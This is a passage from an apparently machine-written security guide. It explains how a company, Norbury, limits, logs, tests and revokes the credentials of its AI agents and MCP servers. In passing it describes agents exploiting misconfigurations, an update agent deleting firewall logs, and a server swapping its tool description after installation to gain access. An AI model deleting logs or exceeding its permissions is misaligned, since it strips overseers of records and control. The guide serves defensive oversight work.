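3. Attempt the operation on another such object with the agent's credential, and save the target system's answer.
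4. Check that the object hasn't changed.

The script runs without the agent's network restrictions, because a blocked connection could look like a refusal. Norbury tests those restrictions separately.

Some tests may fail for reasons that Norbury can't fix at the target. Haulos's app token could open an issue in a public repository outside its list, and the summary poster's token might be able to comment on one. The token for the labeller's separate writing job can also do more than add labels. In these cases, Norbury should record that only the broker or the fixed code prevents the operation, and test that component too.

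Norbury should rerun all 48 tests after every change to a permission, tool or server version. At five seconds each, they take four minutes. A fifth agent would add 12 tests, and another forbidden operation would add four. The tests cover only the operations on the list, so Norbury should add any new ones that incidents reveal. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises October 2026 US government advice to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

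### Fields that connect the logs

Suppose Leila asks the drafter about a complaint, and an investigator later wants to know why somebody's software opened ticket 3107. The answer is spread over several logs:

| Field | Recorded by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | Host application | R-5521, 11:02 |
| Person who asked | Host application | Leila |
| Agent and version | Host application | Reply drafter, version 14 |
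| Call number | Broker | R-5521-3 |
| Server, tool and arguments | Broker | Atlassian's server, read ticket, 3107 |
| Decision and policy version | Broker | Allowed, policy 9 |
| Credential identifier | Broker | A fingerprint of the token, never the token itself |
| Account, object and event number | Jira | Leila through the drafter, ticket 3107, event 88214 |

The investigator starts with Jira's event number, finds it in the broker's log, and follows the request number to Leila. This works only if Jira returns the event number and the broker saves it. Otherwise, the investigator has to match the two records by credential, ticket and time, and the match may be ambiguous if several calls overlap.

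The call number matters because one request can produce many calls. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites BeyondTrust figures in which coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request.

Norbury can also compare the logs to find calls that bypassed the broker. For agent *a*:

unexplained(a) = calls in the target's log \ calls in the broker's log

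A call from the summary poster's account that appears in Jira's log but not the broker's needs attention. Somebody may have copied the key, or the broker may have failed to log the call.

A shared account makes it much harder to trace actions and revoke access. Suppose all four agents use "assistant" and Jira records that "assistant" deleted a ticket at 14:03, when six requests were running. The investigator can trace the deletion if the broker logged the call. Otherwise, the investigator must examine all six requests and the four machines from which the key could have leaked. Norbury also can't revoke the key without stopping all four agents.

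Many companies lack even basic records of what their AI agents do. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from a US counterintelligence agency reporting that 44% of surveyed organizations had little or no visibility into their agents' actions.

The logs have to include refused calls, which may be the earliest sign that an agent is trying something unusual. The agent must not be able to change or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a user asks it to and its file permissions allow it. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

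Norbury should keep the logs for at least a year. In the Drift case, the attacker was in Salesloft's GitHub account in March but didn't use the stolen tokens until August, so a company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost its records from the start of the attack.

### Why approval of an integration expires

When Norbury approves an MCP server, it approves the tools and code that exist that day. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or data access without anyone approving the change. It cites a demonstration in which a server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

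Different controls catch different changes:

| Change | Control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The server adds a tool | A closed list that names the permitted tools | Changes to tools already on the list |
| A tool's description or arguments change | A comparison with a saved copy of the approved version | Changes to the code behind the tool |
| The code of a local server changes | A fixed version, with a fingerprint of the approved files | Behaviour that depends on data fetched later |
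| The code of a hosted server changes | Narrow permissions in the target system | Misuse within those permissions |

Metere acknowledges that his check at connection time doesn't detect later changes to a tool. He recommends a separate monitor that saves each tool's definition under the server's verified identity and compares later versions with the saved one.

Norbury has little control over a hosted server's code, since the vendor can replace it without changing anything Norbury sees. This is another reason to put the limits in the account. The refusal tests would still pass after a harmful update, and correctly so, because they test the account's permissions.

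A server pinned to one version doesn't receive security fixes until somebody updates it. Norbury therefore has to follow security notices for each server and treat each update as a new approval by reading the changes, comparing the tool lists and rerunning the tests. It should also keep the previous version in case the new one causes problems.

Every approval should have an end date, even if nothing appears to have changed, because a vendor can change a default elsewhere in the product that a comparison of tool lists wouldn't reveal. GitHub did this when it removed automatic lockdown four months before GitLost. A six-month limit seems reasonable for Norbury's agents. If nobody renews an approval, the gateway stops forwarding calls to the server it covers.

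### From named owner to removal

An agent can outlast the project it served and the person who set it up. Norbury can prevent this by attaching a few rules to each entry in its registry:

1. **Creation.** The entry names an owner, a deputy, the agent's job and an end date. The account stops working on that date unless the owner renews it.
2. **Renewal.** The owner confirms that the job still exists and removes permissions it no longer needs. Renewal shouldn't be a single click, or owners will renew everything.
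3. **Change of owner.** When the owner changes jobs or leaves, the personnel system alerts an administrator. A new owner has 14 days to review the agent and accept it, and if nobody does, the administrator suspends it.
4. **Removal.** An administrator disables the agent's accounts and waits two weeks to see whether anything depended on them. The administrator then deletes the accounts, keys, channel memberships, app installations and network rules.

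Suppose the head of support, who owns the drafter, moves to sales. Without the third rule, the drafter would keep working for Leila with an owner who no longer knows what support staff need.

Norbury should keep the registry entry and the logs after removal. An investigator may need them months later to find out whose credential appears in an old record.

### A timed revocation drill

A revocation drill measures how long a credential keeps working after someone announces a simulated theft. Timing stops when every copy of the credential has failed. The person on duty should run the drill without the agent's owner, who might be on holiday during a real theft.

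The time when an administrator clicks "revoke" can be misleading, because some copies continue to work. If Norbury acts on copy *i* at minute rᵢ and the copy then works for another ℓᵢ minutes, the last possible use is:

T = max(rᵢ + ℓᵢ), taken over all copies

Norbury might get these results for the drafter:

| Copy | Norbury acts at minute | Works for up to | Stops by minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | 5 | 0 minutes | 5 |
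| Access token issued just before | 5 | 60 minutes | 65 |
| Session cached by an MCP server | 12 | 0 minutes | 12 |
| Separate key held by a connector vendor | 40 | 0 minutes | 40 |

The drill took 65 minutes, although Norbury revoked the refresh token after five. If access tokens lasted 15 minutes, the access token would expire by minute 20, and the drill would take 40 minutes, the time needed to revoke the vendor's key. Reducing the total further would require a faster way to revoke that key.

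The order of revocation also matters. If Norbury revokes the access token first, the thief can use the refresh token to request another. Cached sessions need a separate check because a server may have verified the token once and then stopped checking. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that relies on stored authorization decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components. The attacker can then use account functions that should require a fresh check.

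Norbury has to revoke a vendor-held key at the service that issued it. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, which runs a hosted service, told users in October that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had been exposed. OpenCode said the exposure affected 1.4% of users, some of whom reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

The person on duty also needs permission to act. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has urged organizations to arrange authorization in advance. Norbury should write down who may stop each agent without asking anyone else.

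At the end, Norbury tries each old credential on an operation it normally permits, and every attempt must be refused. Norbury then issues new credentials and reruns the 48 tests before restarting the agent. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly calls for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work, though it is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

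### The six agencies' guidance

The most detailed government advice on these controls is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It is 30 pages long and contains over 100 recommendations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. They warn about agents that have or gain more access than they need, and about attackers who use stolen keys to impersonate an agent. Keys are easier to steal when they never change or when several agents share them. An attacker who impersonates a trusted agent also leaves log entries that look legitimate, which delays discovery of the attack.

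Much of their advice on identity and access matches what Norbury has done, such as narrow roles and a registry of agents. They go further in several places:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, and proves its identity again before every privileged call.
- Credentials for high-impact actions exist only while the agent needs them.
- Agents can't change their own privileges. If one agent delegates to another, the delegation expires and the system records the chain of grants.
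- Unexpected behaviour automatically reduces an agent's permissions.

Norbury's target systems may not support all of these measures. Expiring credentials and a ban on agents editing roles are practical now, but fresh cryptographic proof for every call would probably require new software.

#### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The guidance is inconsistent about whether companies can move beyond low-risk uses of agentic AI. Its introduction says organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", while its conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks. Mayer Brown reads the guidance as advice to proceed step by step, and so does Crowell & Moring in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. A strict limit would probably allow Norbury to use only the issue labeller, because its other three agents read customer tickets, private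 repositories or production logs.

The best argument for a strict limit is that it still helps when other controls fail. If an agent never has access to sensitive data or important systems, a mistake in a role or network rule can do only limited damage. The agencies argue that companies should expect agents to behave unexpectedly until standards and evaluation methods mature.

Human supervision may not be an adequate substitute for limiting an agent's access. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, a US customs official says a person must always be involved, but Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubts that agencies have the resources to involve someone at every step. Rojas says he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges. He favours restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, which would still let agents do a good deal of work.

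The argument against a strict limit is that much of the benefit comes from sensitive material. For example, the drafter can't explain a wrong invoice without reading the customer's ticket. For many simple, repetitive tasks, an ordinary script may be safer, and the agencies advise companies to consider alternatives to agents.

The limit could also hold back defenders. A speaker in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* argues that defenders will have to use the same tools as attackers to respond at the same speed. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, Chris Harris of the security company DTEX says organizations have to accept some risk. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that five of the six agencies later advised companies to prioritize cyber defence and incident response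 over routine work, such as drafting email, when allocating AI capacity. That advice concerns AI use in general and doesn't endorse broad permissions for agents, but it is in tension with a ban on sensitive tasks.

A task's description is also a poor guide to its risk. The GitLost workflow had the harmless-sounding task of answering public issues, but its credential could read private repositories. Norbury's log reader handles sensitive data, but it can't change the logs or send them outside the company.

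The step-by-step reading therefore seems better for Norbury. Norbury can start with the labeller, then add the other agents one at a time as each passes its refusal tests and revocation drill. A company that can't run these tests has a much stronger reason to follow the strict limit.

### Evidence for a reviewer to request

A reviewer who didn't set up the integrations can judge the work by asking for:

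- The registry, with an owner and end date for every agent, alongside a fresh export of accounts and apps from each target system.
- The target systems' saved answers to all 48 refusal tests, dated after the latest permission or tool change.
- A list of operations that only a gateway, broker or fixed code prevents, with test results for that component.
- A live demonstration that traces one entry, chosen by the reviewer from a target system's log, to the person or schedule that started it.
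- The approved version and tool list for each MCP server, compared with what the server offers today.
- For an agent whose owner has moved, the new owner's acceptance or the record of its suspension.
- The timings from the last revocation drill, including vendors' copies, and the refusals that the old credentials received afterwards.
- The record of a successful restore from a backup that no agent can delete.
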